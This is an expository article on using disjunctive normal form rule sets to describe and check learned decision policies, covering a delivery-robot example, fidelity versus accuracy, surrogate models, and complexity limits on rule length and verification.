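# Disjunctive normal form rules as readable descriptions of learned decision policies

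## What a DNF rule set is and how it describes a decision policy

A logical formula is in disjunctive normal form (DNF) if it consists of one or more lists of conditions, with "and" between the conditions in each list and "or" between the lists. Any yes-or-no function of yes-or-no inputs can be written this way, which is one reason circuit designers and logicians use DNF. Machine-learning researchers also use it to describe trained neural networks. A network stores what it has learned in a very large number of numerical weights, and it is hard to work out the reasons for its decisions from them. A short DNF formula is easy to read, so if it makes the same decisions as the network, people can inspect the network by reading the formula. Most of the difficulties concern whether the formula does make the same decisions.

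The vocabulary is small. A *predicate* is a yes-or-no question about a situation, such as "is the obstacle closer than 2 metres?". A *literal* is a predicate or its negation. A *rule* is a list of literals, and it fires when all of them are true. A *rule set* is a collection of rules: the decision is "yes" if at least one rule fires and "no" otherwise. The *width* of a rule is the number of literals in it. For a rule set with m rules, where rule i has width nᵢ, the general formula is

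$$h(x) = \bigvee_{i=1}^{m} \; \bigwedge_{j=1}^{n_i} \ell_{ij}(x)$$

Here x is the situation, each ℓ is a literal, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) uses this definition and adds the condition that no predicate occurs twice in the same rule. The size of a rule set can mean the number of rules or the total number of literals, and *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (2021) uses both measures.

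Rule sets handle numeric features by comparing them with thresholds, so age can appear in a predicate such as "age at most 45". *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (Lawless, Dash and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two rules for predicting that a defendant will reoffend. The first applies to people aged 45 or less with at least 3 priors and a positive "score factor", and the second to people aged 45 or more with at least 20 priors. The rules have widths three and two, respectively.

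### A worked example

Consider a delivery robot that must decide, many times a minute, whether to stop. It stops if

- (person ahead AND closer than 2 m), OR
- (sensor fault), OR
- (battery low AND at dock).

"Closer than 2 m" refers to the nearest object of any kind, so it can be true when no person is there. Five predicates have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of values. The robot stops in all 16 combinations where the sensor has a fault. In the other 16, it drives on only if the first and third rules both fail. Each of those rules has two literals, so it fails in three of the four combinations of its own predicates, and both fail in 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. The robot therefore drives on in 9 combinations and stops in 23.

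A table with 32 rows would hold the same information as the three rules, but the rules are more useful because a person can trace each stop to the rule that fired. If the robot halts in a corridor with a person 1.5 m ahead and nothing else wrong, the first rule is the reason and the battery is irrelevant. When more than one rule fires, as happens in 8 of the 23 combinations, each of those rules is sufficient by itself. A reader can also see what the rules leave out. None of the rules includes speed, so the robot keeps the same 2 m margin at walking pace and at full speed. Someone who knows nothing about the software can notice this and ask whether 2 m is enough.

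Explaining a "no" is less convenient. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2024) points out that the only explanation of a negative decision is the negation of all the rules, which grows with the rule set. For the robot, the negation is "no sensor fault, AND (no person ahead OR nothing within 2 m), AND (battery not low OR not at dock)". This is an AND of ORs, called conjunctive normal form. De Morgan's laws turn the negation of any OR of ANDs into an AND of ORs, and Lawless and colleagues use the same laws to learn both kinds of formula with one method. Multiplying out the brackets gives ordinary rules for "drive on", but there are four of them, each of width three, while "stop" needed only three rules of width two or less, and for some decisions the growth is far worse.

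### Three ways to turn a formula into a policy

A policy is a function from situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The robot has only two actions, so a single yes-or-no formula is enough to specify which one it takes. Describing a policy with more actions requires choosing how to encode them in yes-or-no formulas.

One option is to put the action inside the formula. In Silver, Allen and colleagues (2019), *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, the formula h(s, a) takes a state s together with a candidate action a and returns 1 if the action is acceptable there. Their method, Logical Program Policies, learns to play games on a grid, where an action is a click on a cell. A predicate can ask, for instance, whether the cell to the right of the clicked one has a certain value. The policy then chooses evenly among the accepted actions:

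$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{h(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} h(s,a')}$$

If the formula accepts two clicks out of a hundred, each of the two has probability one half. If it accepts none, this probability is undefined, so Silver and colleagues let the policy choose uniformly among all actions. This does little harm in a game, but a robot would act at random in any situation that no rule covers. The encoding works for boards of any size because the same formula applies to every action, but a single formula cannot express a 70 to 30 preference between two actions.

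Another option is to write one formula per action. Suppose we keep the robot's formula for "stop" and add two more: "slow down" if a person is ahead, and "drive on" if no person is ahead and the battery is not low. If a person is 1 m ahead, the formulas for "stop" and "slow down" are both true. If nobody is ahead, the battery is low, there is no sensor fault and the dock is far away, all three formulas are false and the robot has no instruction.

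Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, avoids this by defining a classifier as a set of formulas, one per class, that are mutually exclusive and together cover every case. In one example, three features with three values each give 27 possible inputs, and the three formulas cover 20, 3 and 4 of them. Learned formulas are not guaranteed to have these properties, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, knew of no rigorous method that ensures them for learned rule sets. They also note that checking the recorded data is not enough, since two rules can still clash on inputs outside it.

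Policies that deliberately randomize their actions have a second requirement, that the probabilities of the actions sum to one. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, call this *probabilistic* mutual exclusivity and distinguish it from *logical* mutual exclusivity, where exactly one action's formula is true. A plain network of DNF formulas provides neither, and they designed theirs to provide both when the best policy is deterministic.

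The third encoding describes a single warning decision, with "no" as the default, rather than the whole policy. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) model how individual annotators, human or machine, label text as safe or unsafe. A text counts as safe unless at least one rule fires. They also exclude negations because, they argue, people can list what makes a text unsafe much more easily than everything that makes it safe. Without negations the rule set is *monotone*, meaning that making more predicates true can change a "no" to a "yes" but never the reverse. The rules cannot conflict because they all give the same answer, but a dangerous text that no rule covers counts as safe by default.

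### Ordered lists and decision trees

An *ordered rule list* resolves clashes between rules by ranking them. The first rule that applies determines the answer, and a default is used if none applies. When every rule in the list leads to "yes" and the default is "no", the order makes no difference and the list is a rule set. When the rules lead to different answers, each rule after the first has an unstated condition that no earlier rule applies. Yang and van Leeuwen illustrate this with flight delays. One rule gives a 72% chance of delay for winter flights in snow, and another gives 35% for evening departures from a large hub. If the snow rule comes first, the second rule covers only evening departures from a large hub that are *not* winter flights in snow.

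Hidden conditions of this kind mislead readers even in short lists. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev construct a list of six rules and a default in which the second rule fires on a given input and returns 0. That rule's three conditions do not guarantee a 0, although they look like the explanation. If two other features change, the first rule fires and returns 1. The smallest correct explanation they give keeps two of the three conditions and adds one from outside the rule. Converting such a list into a DNF rule set requires writing out the hidden exceptions.

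A *decision tree* asks one question at a time and branches on the answer. Converting it is mechanical: each path that ends in "yes" becomes one rule, with the answers along the path as its literals. Silver and colleagues and Skirzyński and colleagues both obtain their formulas this way, by training a tree with standard software and collecting the paths. Take a tree for the robot that asks first about the sensor, then about a person, then (if there is one) about the distance, and last about the battery and the dock. It has four paths to "stop":

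- sensor fault
- no fault, person ahead, closer than 2 m
- no fault, person ahead, not closer than 2 m, battery low, at dock
- no fault, no person ahead, battery low, at dock

These four rules produce the same 23 stops as the original three, but use 13 literals instead of 5. The extra literals appear because a tree's paths cannot overlap. The second path includes "no fault" only because the tree had already dealt with faults. In a tree for tic-tac-toe, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev found a path with five conditions, though two of them were enough to determine the decision. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) examines a textbook tree with only two tests and three paths, and even there one path has an unnecessary condition. So rules taken from a tree usually need pruning before anyone reads them as reasons. The advantage of a tree is that every situation follows exactly one path, so it never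 gives two actions or none.

### A rule set as a hypothesis

So far the rules have been the robot's own program. Suppose instead that the robot runs on a trained network, and that an engineer wrote the three rules after watching it for a week, during which only 14 of the 32 combinations came up. The rule set also predicts what the robot will do in the other 18, so it is a hypothesis about the robot as well as a summary of the log. The engineer can test it by putting the robot in its dock with a low battery, a clear floor and working sensors. If the robot tries to drive off, that single case shows that the rule set is wrong as an exact description.

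The failed case also helps the engineer repair the rules. If the robot drives on although a rule fired, that rule is too broad. If it stops although no rule fired, a rule is missing or an existing one is too narrow. It is worse if the robot sometimes stops and sometimes drives on when all five predicates have the same values. Then either its policy involves chance and the engineer has to compare frequencies, or it depends on something the predicates leave out, perhaps speed. If the policy depends on such an omitted factor, no formula over these five predicates can be right, however long it is.

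Few rule sets for real systems survive as exact descriptions, so researchers report how good the match is. They use three measures that are easy to confuse. *Accuracy* is the share of cases in which the decision is correct by some outside standard. *Fidelity* is the share of cases in which the rule set decides as the system does, right or wrong. *Reward earned*, or return, is what a policy collects when it acts in its environment. Its usual definition is the expected sum of the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on that the policy π collects step by step, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

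$$\text{return}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \,\right]$$

A rule set's fidelity to a system can differ from its accuracy. Suppose a system is correct in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a rule set agrees with it in 95. The rule set is correct 95 times if all five disagreements fall on the system's mistakes, but only 85 times if they all fall on cases the system got right. Its fidelity is 95% either way. A rule set with perfect fidelity reproduces all ten mistakes, which is why it is useful to someone looking for them.

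Fidelity and reward also measure different things. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) report the two separately for simple policies that they fitted to trained game-playing networks. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a decision tree copied from a network that plays Ms. Pac-Man outperformed the network. The tree is a better player but must be an inexact description, since identical behaviour would have earned the same reward. It is more dangerous when a copy has high fidelity but performs badly in a critical situation. For example, a copy of the delivery robot's policy could agree with the original in 99.9% of situations and fail only when a person steps in front of the robot.

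Fidelity also depends on the states in which one measures it. A copy that makes one small error can drift into states that the original never visits, and its accuracy on the original's path is then a poor guide to its behavior. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted roughly 40,000 simpler policies, including trees and linear formulas, to trained networks. Copies trained only on states the network visited did worse than copies also trained on the network's actions for states the copies themselves had reached. One variant of this training also weights each state by how much the worst possible action there would reduce the expected return, so that the copy fits most closely where errors could do the most harm.

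Skirzyński and colleagues combine the measures in one search problem. They look for the DNF formula that reproduces the most recorded decisions, from those that stay within a chosen width and achieve at least a share α of the original policy's expected return.

### Describing a system or replacing it

A rule set that matches another system may be a *surrogate*, which describes that system while the system still makes the decisions, or it may make the decisions itself. The rules can be identical in both cases, but a reader can draw different conclusions from them.

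Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using surrogates for high-stakes decisions. If a surrogate agrees with a system 90% of the time, it is wrong about the rest of the system's decisions, and the reader doesn't know which ones those are. If it always agreed, the rules could replace the system. Rudin also objects that a surrogate can match the system's decisions by using different features. Criminal history and age correlate with race in American data, so a surrogate could attribute a prediction to race even though the system never uses race.

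A rule set can also omit features that the policy uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, and then a rule-based surrogate that mentioned neither and still had 98.2% fidelity. Of the law students who saw the classifier itself, 9.1% would have trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw only the surrogate. The 41 participants were split across four versions, so each percentage comes from about ten people. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can use different features from the system it describes. Suppose two features x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, the system answers "yes" when x₂ ≥ 0, and the surrogate answers "yes" when x₁ ≥ 0. They always agree on the data, but only an artificial case in which x₁ and x₂ differ can reveal that they use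 different features. This is a good reason to test rule sets on constructed cases as well as recorded ones.

When the rules themselves make the decisions, the missing speed condition means that the robot's decisions don't depend on speed, whereas a surrogate may omit a condition that the policy uses. Rudin makes the same point about COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which many judges may not know but could see in a transparent model.

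Kohler and colleagues found mixed evidence for the common worry that replacing a network with something readable hurts performance. Their simpler policies almost always matched the networks on easy control tasks but did worse on average on simulated robots and Atari games. More readable policies did not always perform worse than less readable ones. These results do not directly concern DNF rule sets, but some of the policies were decision trees, which can be converted into DNF rule sets.

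Even a deployed rule set is only as readable as its predicates. If the delivery robot had a single predicate, "the situation is dangerous", its policy would shrink to one rule of width one, but everything a reader would want to inspect would be inside that predicate. The policies in Qian and colleagues take as input 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the game's image. A short rule over such numbers can still mean little to a reader until someone works out what each number represents.

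Oesterling and colleagues guard against part of this by keeping their predicates factual. A predicate records that a text mentions a weapon but not that the mention is harmful, so the judgement about harm has to appear in the rules, where a reader can see it. Thresholds need similar care, because a clear predicate such as "closer than 2 m" still treats a person at 1.9 m and a person at 10 cm as the same case.

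## Mathematical limits on what a short rule set can express

A rule set that runs to thousands of lines is hard to understand even if its predicates are clear. For several important functions, the minimum length of an equivalent rule set is known exactly from mathematical results.

Every yes-or-no function of finitely many predicates can be written as a rule set. To construct one, we list every combination of predicate values in a table and turn each row where the answer is "yes" into a rule that states the value of every predicate. Exactly one rule fires in each "yes" row, and none fires in the other rows. If the answer is never "yes", the rule set is empty. For the delivery robot, this method gives 23 rules with five literals each, or 115 literals, while the original three rules used five literals in total.

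The existence of a DNF does not show that anyone could read it. With 20 predicates, the truth table has 1,048,576 rows, and most functions have no short rule set. Each predicate can appear in a rule unchanged, appear negated or be absent, so there are 3²⁰ possible rules and fewer than 2³¹⁸ rule sets of at most ten rules. There are 2 to the power 1,048,576 functions, far more than those rule sets can express. Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, cite a sharper result for functions of n predicates chosen at random: almost always, every rule has at least n − log₂(3n) literals, which means 15 or more for 20 predicates.

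Unlike random functions, many learned policies have enough structure for a short description. But some highly structured functions also need long rule sets.

### Implicants and prime implicants

An *implicant* of a function is a list of literals that makes the function true whenever all of them are true. Every rule in a correct rule set is an implicant, since otherwise it would sometimes fire wrongly. A *prime implicant* is an implicant that stops being one if any literal is removed. In the robot's decision tree, "no fault, person ahead, closer than 2 m" is an implicant of "stop", but it is not prime because the last two literals are enough. Trimming every rule to a prime implicant never changes a decision, so anyone looking for the shortest rule set need only consider prime implicants. Darwiche also uses prime implicants to explain single decisions, as the minimal aspects of a case that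 guarantee its outcome.

A short rule set may not need every prime implicant. Suppose a robot stops if (at dock AND battery low) OR (not at dock AND person ahead). "Battery low AND person ahead" is also a prime implicant, because when both conditions hold, the robot stops whether or not it is at the dock. But the original two terms already cover those cases, so adding it doesn't change when the robot stops. Finding the smallest set of prime implicants that describes the whole policy can take a lot of computation, which the next section covers.

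Monotone functions are simpler. *On DNF approximators for monotone Boolean functions* (Blais, Håstad and colleagues, 2013) describes a unique standard rule set for each one, consisting of all its prime implicants. Allowing negations cannot make this rule set shorter. If a correct rule for a monotone function contains "not p", deleting that literal is always safe, because the rule already guaranteed a "yes" with p false, and making p true cannot turn a "yes" into a "no". Oesterling and colleagues therefore do not lengthen their rule sets by excluding negations, provided that the annotator's policy is monotone.

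### Orderly functions with long rule sets

Suppose a stairwell light has ten switches, any of which turns it on or off, and the light is on when an odd number of switches are up. This function is called *parity*. A rule for "on" that mentioned only nine switches would still fire after someone flipped the tenth and turned the light off. Each rule therefore has to mention all ten switches, so it fires in exactly one of the 1,024 combinations. The light is on in half of them, so the rule set needs 512 rules of width 10. For n switches, it needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules of width n. Blais and Tan credit this result to a 1961 theorem by Lupanov, which also shows that no function of n predicates needs more rules.

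Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) point out in *Interpretable DNFs* that the only sufficient reason for any decision of the parity function is the complete list of input values, even though changing any single value reverses the decision. For example, flipping any one of the switches that control a stairway light turns it on or off, but explaining why the light is on requires the position of every switch.

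Voting gives another example. A *threshold condition*, or M-of-N condition, holds when at least M of N listed literals are true. Take a committee of eleven that passes a motion with at least six votes. Any rule for "passed" must include at least six "yes" votes, or it would fire on a motion that failed. Now take a motion with exactly six votes in favour. Some rule fires, and the "yes" votes it mentions must be those six. Every other group of six needs a rule of its own, so the rule set needs one for each possible group:

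$$\binom{11}{6} = 462$$

A weighted sum states the same function in one line, with xᵢ equal to 1 if member i votes "yes" and 0 otherwise:

$$x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{11} \ge 6$$

By a 1954 theorem of Quine's, which Blais and Tan also cite, no monotone function of eleven predicates needs more rules than this one. Small threshold conditions need few rules, though. A 2-of-3 condition takes three rules of width two, and a later section describes a neuron that encodes such a condition.

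Each of the committee's decisions is easy to explain, because either six members voted for the motion or six voted against it. The rule set is long because there are many different reasons of this kind, which a reader who looks at only one decision at a time might not notice. A decision tree handles this function badly in a different way. Cooper and colleagues note that the votes can alternate between "yes" and "no", so at least one path has to check all eleven votes.

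Rule sets also grow when a policy requires many either-or conditions to hold at once. Suppose an aircraft may depart if, for each of ten systems, the main unit or its backup works. This is an AND of ten two-way ORs, with 20 literals. Each rule for "depart" must include one working unit per system, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules of width 10. None is redundant, because when exactly one unit works in each system, some rule must fire, and it must include all ten working units, since losing any one would ground the aircraft. In general, an AND of n two-way ORs over separate predicates expands to 2ⁿ rules.

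"Do not depart", however, needs only ten rules of width two, each covering the case where one system's main unit and backup have both failed. Writing rules for the other answer can therefore give a shorter description. But a reader may need reasons for both answers, and Cooper and colleagues call a family of classifiers interpretable only if, for some fixed k, rules of width at most k can describe both the "yes" and the "no" decisions of every classifier in the family. They prove that a function with this property needs at most kᵏ rules for each answer, however many predicates there are. For k = 3, that is 27 rules for each answer, even with a thousand predicates. Some functions reach this limit. For example, if three rules of width three describe "yes" using nine predicates, with none shared between rules, then "no" needs exactly 27 rules.

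### Boxes and staircases

With numerical features, a predicate such as "age at least 40" divides the space of cases along a line (or a plane, with more features) perpendicular to the age axis. A rule combines several such predicates, so it covers a box with sides parallel to the axes, possibly open on some sides. A rule set covers a union of these boxes, which may overlap.

One of Darwiche's examples is a decision tree that classifies people by age and body mass index (BMI). Its "yes" region is the union of three boxes:

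- BMI at least 30
- age at least 18 AND BMI at least 27
- age at least 40 AND BMI at least 25

On a chart of BMI against age, the boundary drops in two steps as age increases. The rule set is an exact description if the tree's designers intended those steps. But if the true boundary is a slanted line, the steps only approximate it, and the rules treat a 39-year-old and a 40-year-old differently without good reason.

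To see how good such an approximation can be, give the delivery robot a speed sensor and suppose that it should stop whenever it would reach an obstacle within two seconds. If its speed is v metres per second and the obstacle is d metres away, this means d < 2v. Let v range up to 2 and d up to 4. Four rules that never fire wrongly are

- speed at least 0.4 AND distance below 0.8
- speed at least 0.8 AND distance below 1.6
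- speed at least 1.2 AND distance below 2.4
- speed at least 1.6 AND distance below 3.2

The rules miss the small triangles between the steps and the line, which make up 10% of the whole rectangle of speeds and distances. At 1.5 m/s with an obstacle 2.8 m away, for example, the robot should stop but no rule fires. Reducing the gap to 1% with evenly spaced steps takes 49 rules. Moving the steps to the other side of the line makes the rules safe because they cover every necessary stop, but the robot then also stops when it doesn't need to. With more features, the slanted boundary has more dimensions and the number of boxes grows much faster. The committee needs 462 rules for the same reason, since the boundary set by its vote count cuts across eleven axes at once.

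### What the predicates have to supply

A rule set's decision depends only on the current values of its predicates, so the rule set cannot represent a policy's response to anything those predicates do not encode.

Rules that use only present-tense predicates cannot describe a policy that depends on memory. If the robot waits five seconds after a person has left the corridor, "person ahead" is false both during the wait and after it, so the rules need a predicate such as "a person was ahead in the last five seconds". Rules can count over a fixed list of predicates, though they become long, as in the committee example. "More than five people in the corridor" has no fixed list to count over. Relations between objects raise a similar difficulty. "Someone is walking towards the robot" could become one predicate for each person, but only if the designer knows in advance how many people there can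 be. "The person nearest the door is carrying a box" also requires comparing people with one another.

A logical formula can reproduce a classifier's decisions exactly and still omit how strong the evidence was. Darwiche describes a classifier that computes the probability of pregnancy from three medical tests and answers "yes" if that probability is at least 0.90. The exact formula for its decisions gives the same answer for a probability of 0.91 as for 0.999, and the same answer for 0.89 as for 0.01, so a doctor can't tell from the formula whether to repeat a test. A single formula also loses a 70 to 30 preference between actions, though one could write separate rule sets for "the probability of stopping is at least 0.7" and for other levels.

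Limits of this kind set a minimum error for short rule sets. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) observe in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* that the best classifier in a readable subset can never have a lower error than the best one in the full set. In practice, though, the readable classifier that a learner finds may be more accurate than the one it finds in the full set. With limited data, it may miss the best classifier in the full set, and a smaller set leaves less room for overfitting.

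### Dropping the wide rules

So far the rule sets have had to be right in every case. If a few errors are acceptable, one well-known result allows a large saving. Suppose the predicates behave like independent fair coins, each true half the time. A rule of width w then fires with probability 2⁻ʷ, so wide rules hardly ever fire. Take a set of s rules and drop every rule wider than log₂(s/ε), where ε is the error one is willing to accept. Each dropped rule fires with probability below ε/s, and there are at most s of them, so

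$$\Pr[\text{some dropped rule fires}] \;\le\; \sum_{i\ \text{dropped}} 2^{-w_i} \;<\; s \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{s} \;=\; \varepsilon$$

For s = 100 and ε = 0.01, log₂(10,000) is about 13.3, so every rule with 14 or more literals can be dropped. A rule of width 14 fires once in 16,384 situations on average, and a hundred of them together would fire in at most about 0.6% of situations. The bound does not depend on the number of predicates. Lecomte and Tan (2021), in *Sharper bounds on the Fourier concentration of DNFs*, stress that the new rule set is the old one with some rules dropped. The remaining rules are unchanged, and the only possible error is a missed "yes".

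Gopalan, Meka and Reingold (2012) prove a kind of converse in *DNF Sparsification and a Faster Deterministic Counting Algorithm*. They show that any set of narrow rules, however many it contains, has a close approximation whose length depends only on the rules' width and the permitted error. Part of their method is to look for rules that share a common core. Suppose 50 rules all contain "person ahead" and each adds two predicates that no other rule uses. If a person is ahead, the chance that all 50 pairs fail is (3/4)⁵⁰, less than one in a million, so "person ahead" can replace all 50 rules.

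How much approximation helps depends on the function, and it helps little for parity. With 512 rules and ε = 0.01, the cut-off is above 15 literals, so it removes none of the rules. Blais and Tan prove that no other method would help much, because any rule set with error ε needs width at least (1 − 2ε)n. For ten switches and 1% error, at least one rule must still include all ten. At 25% error, they give a construction with 32 rules of width 5. It splits the switches into two groups of five and answers "on" if either group has an even number up. This is always right when the light is on, because an odd total splits into one odd and one even group, but it is wrong half the time when the light is off. The 32 rules therefore only halve the 50% error of always answering "off".

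Majority votes are much easier to approximate. For a fixed error, the number of rules grows roughly like 2 to the power √n, up to a constant in the exponent, a result that Blais and Tan attribute to O'Donnell and Wimmer. But Blais and colleagues show that if the rules may never fire wrongly, even allowing a 10% error requires a number of rules whose exponent is close to n. The saving depends on rules that are not implicants, which sometimes give a "yes" where the answer should be "no". These errors are false alarms in a warning system and more serious in a system that grants permissions. Negations never shorten an exact rule set for a monotone function, but Blais and colleagues also found monotone functions for which negations shorten an approximate one from the order of n² rules to the order of n.

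The coin assumption matters a great deal when applying these results to a real policy. One problem is that all errors count equally in the guarantee. If a robot decides ten times a second, a situation with probability 1 in 16,384 comes up about twice an hour, and it might be the one where stopping matters most. A wide rule may be wide because it describes an unusual combination of failures.

Real predicates are also rarely independent or true exactly half the time. If each of 14 independent literals is true 95% of the time, a rule containing all of them fires 49% of the time, and dropping it could cause errors in almost half of all situations. If 14 predicates all become true when it rains, a rule that lists them fires whenever it rains. Numerical thresholds on the same quantity are correlated too, since anything closer than 2 m is also closer than 3 m. A sensible fix is to measure how often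 each wide rule fires in the situations the system actually meets, and add up those frequencies. The sum bounds the rate of new errors in those situations, whatever the correlations. A rule that rarely fires may still cover a case with serious consequences, so someone has to read the wide rules before deleting them.

### Richer predicates and their cost

Better predicates can avoid most of these limits. If "an odd number of switches are up" is a predicate, parity takes one rule of width one. Similarly, the rules no longer need a staircase to approximate the boundary when "the robot would reach the obstacle within two seconds" is a predicate.

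Rosenberg, Brubaker and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas*, add counting operators such as AtLeast, AtMost and Choose (exactly k) to the usual AND and OR. They had checklists in mind, such as requiring a patient to have a minimum number of listed symptoms. "At least 3 of 5" is then a single operator over five literals. A decision tree that they trained on the same function had 19 splits, and a conjunctive normal form from a standard encoding had 13 clauses and 29 literals. An ordinary DNF would need ten rules of three literals each. Most people understand "at least 3 of these 5" at once but would have trouble recognizing it in ten separate rules.

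Still, the complexity has moved into the vocabulary, and whether that helps depends on how easily a reader can understand and check the new predicate. Counting to three is easy, and the two-second predicate is fairly easy too, since an engineer can compute it from speed and distance. "The situation is dangerous" is much harder to check because it hides the whole policy. A fair measure of length would count the definitions of the predicates along with the rules. Dziugaite and colleagues similarly treat readability as a property of how someone writes a classifier down, since people may be able to interpret one representation of a function but not another.

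Even everyday predicates take work to choose. *BoolXLLM* (Cheng, Kadıoğlu and Wang, 2026) gives an example rule for predicting whether a bank's customer will buy a product: the last call lasted more than 393 seconds, OR "nr.employed" is at most 5076, OR the month is March. The rule has only three literals, but they mean little without background knowledge. Automatic methods also tend to produce cut-offs such as "age above 36.33", and Cheng and colleagues had a language model suggest rounder ones, such as 35 for age. On their bank data, changing 393 seconds to 400 did not reduce predictive power.

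The model also generated plain-language explanations of the rules, which should be read with more caution. For a similar rule, one explanation was that March might matter because of tax refunds. That may be true, but the rule only includes the month. A reader who mistakes the explanation for part of the rule will believe something about the bank's customers that the rule does not support.

A larger vocabulary also makes the right rule harder to find. With 100 predicates there are about 1.3 million possible rules of width three, and with 1,000 there are about 1.3 billion. As the number of candidates grows, more of them will fit a fixed set of recorded decisions by chance.

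## Mathematical results on checking a rule set and its match with a network

An inspector can use a rule set to answer questions about situations that nobody has observed. For the delivery robot's three rules, a computer can settle any such question by checking all 32 combinations of predicate values. Fifty predicates have about 10¹⁵ combinations, so the inspector needs a method that works on the rules themselves. A single pass through the rules is enough to answer some questions. For others, every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the rule set in the worst case.

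### "Ever" and "always"

Suppose an inspector asks whether the robot ever stops when no person is ahead and the battery is not low. The first rule requires a person ahead and the third requires a low battery, so neither can fire. The second requires only a sensor fault, which is compatible with both conditions, so the answer is yes. The same method works for any question of the form "does it ever do A when B holds?", provided that B is a list of literals. A computer can check whether any rule for A is compatible with B in a fraction of a second, even for thousands of rules.

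"Does it always do A when B holds?" is harder to answer because several rules can together cover every case of B even if no single rule does. With the previous section's rules, (at dock AND battery low) OR (not at dock AND person ahead), a robot always stops when the battery is low and a person is ahead. The first rule covers this situation at the dock and the second covers it elsewhere, so the two cases have to be considered separately. If B leaves 30 predicates open, there can be a billion cases. Good methods skip most of them, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every rule set.

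This question is coNP-complete. A problem is in *coNP* if every "no" answer has a short proof, which here is a single situation in which B holds and no rule fires. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. The question is at least as hard as *satisfiability* (SAT), the problem of finding truth values that make an AND of ORs true. By De Morgan's laws, the negation of an AND of ORs is a rule set, and the truth values exist exactly when that rule set sometimes gives a "no". A fast way to tell whether a rule set always gives a "yes" would therefore solve every SAT problem quickly.

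This difficulty disappears if the rules have no negations. In such a monotone rule set, a rule is least likely to fire when every predicate that B leaves open is false, so it is enough to check that case. The delivery robot's rules are monotone. To check whether it always stops when a person is ahead and the battery is low, we set the other three predicates to false. No rule fires, so the robot does not always stop. For example, the person may be 5 m away and the robot far from its dock. Oesterling and colleagues excluded negations for a different reason, but their rule sets can be checked in the same way.

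### Comparing and shortening rule sets

Deciding whether two rule sets always agree is also coNP-complete. One checks that whenever a rule in either set fires, the other set gives a "yes". Each of the four rules from the robot's decision tree contains all the literals of one of its three original rules, so the original set gives a "yes" whenever a tree rule fires. The other direction takes more work, because all four tree rules are needed to cover the original rule that fires when the battery is low and the robot is at its dock. In that situation, the first tree rule fires if there is a fault. If there is no fault, the second fires if a person is within 2 m, the third if the person is farther away, and the fourth if nobody is ahead.

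Two decision trees are easier to compare. They disagree exactly when a "yes" path in one is compatible with a "no" path in the other, and a computer can quickly check every pair. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that deciding whether a single tree matches an ensemble of voting trees is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as SAT.

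Finding the shortest equivalent rule set is harder still, because it requires choosing a candidate and then confirming that it agrees with the original in every situation, and the confirmation alone is coNP-complete. *The Minimum Equivalent DNF Problem and Shortest Implicants* (Umans, 2001) proves that this problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains both NP and coNP. *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems* (Dick and Umans, 2009) shows that it is just as hard to guarantee a rule set within a factor of roughly n^(1/3) of the shortest, where n is the length of the original.

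A more modest goal is to delete rules until every remaining one is necessary. The result can depend on the order of deletion and can be much longer than the shortest possible rule set. For example, none of the tree's four rules can be deleted, because each covers situations the others do not, yet the robot's original three rules are much shorter.

### Explaining one decision

When the answer is "yes", the rule that fired is a *sufficient reason*, a part of the situation that guarantees the decision whatever the rest is. It may include unnecessary conditions, such as "no fault" in the tree's rules. To trim a rule, one removes each literal in turn, asks whether the decision still always follows, and puts the literal back if it does not. A rule of width w takes w of these "always" questions.

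Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, distinguish two kinds of unnecessary literal. The first kind follows from the rest of its rule, as "closer than 3 m" does when the rule also contains "closer than 2 m". The second kind can be removed because the rule would then extend only to situations that other rules already cover. For example, "no fault" is unnecessary if other rules already cover the fault situations that removing it would add. If a rule set has neither kind and never gives conflicting answers, the rule that fired is a minimal reason for the decision. They found the second kind in 175 of 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, a popular software library, and the checks on the other 21 ran out of time. On average, a third of the literals in those 175 trees were unnecessary in this way.

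A reason is minimal if none of its conditions can be removed, but a different reason may be shorter. If the robot has a sensor fault and a person is 1 m ahead, both "person ahead, closer than 2 m" and "sensor fault" are minimal. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) shows that finding the shortest reason is NP-complete even for a kind of decision diagram that generalizes trees. It is easy for a single weighted sum, such as the committee vote from the previous section, because the search can start with the features that count most.

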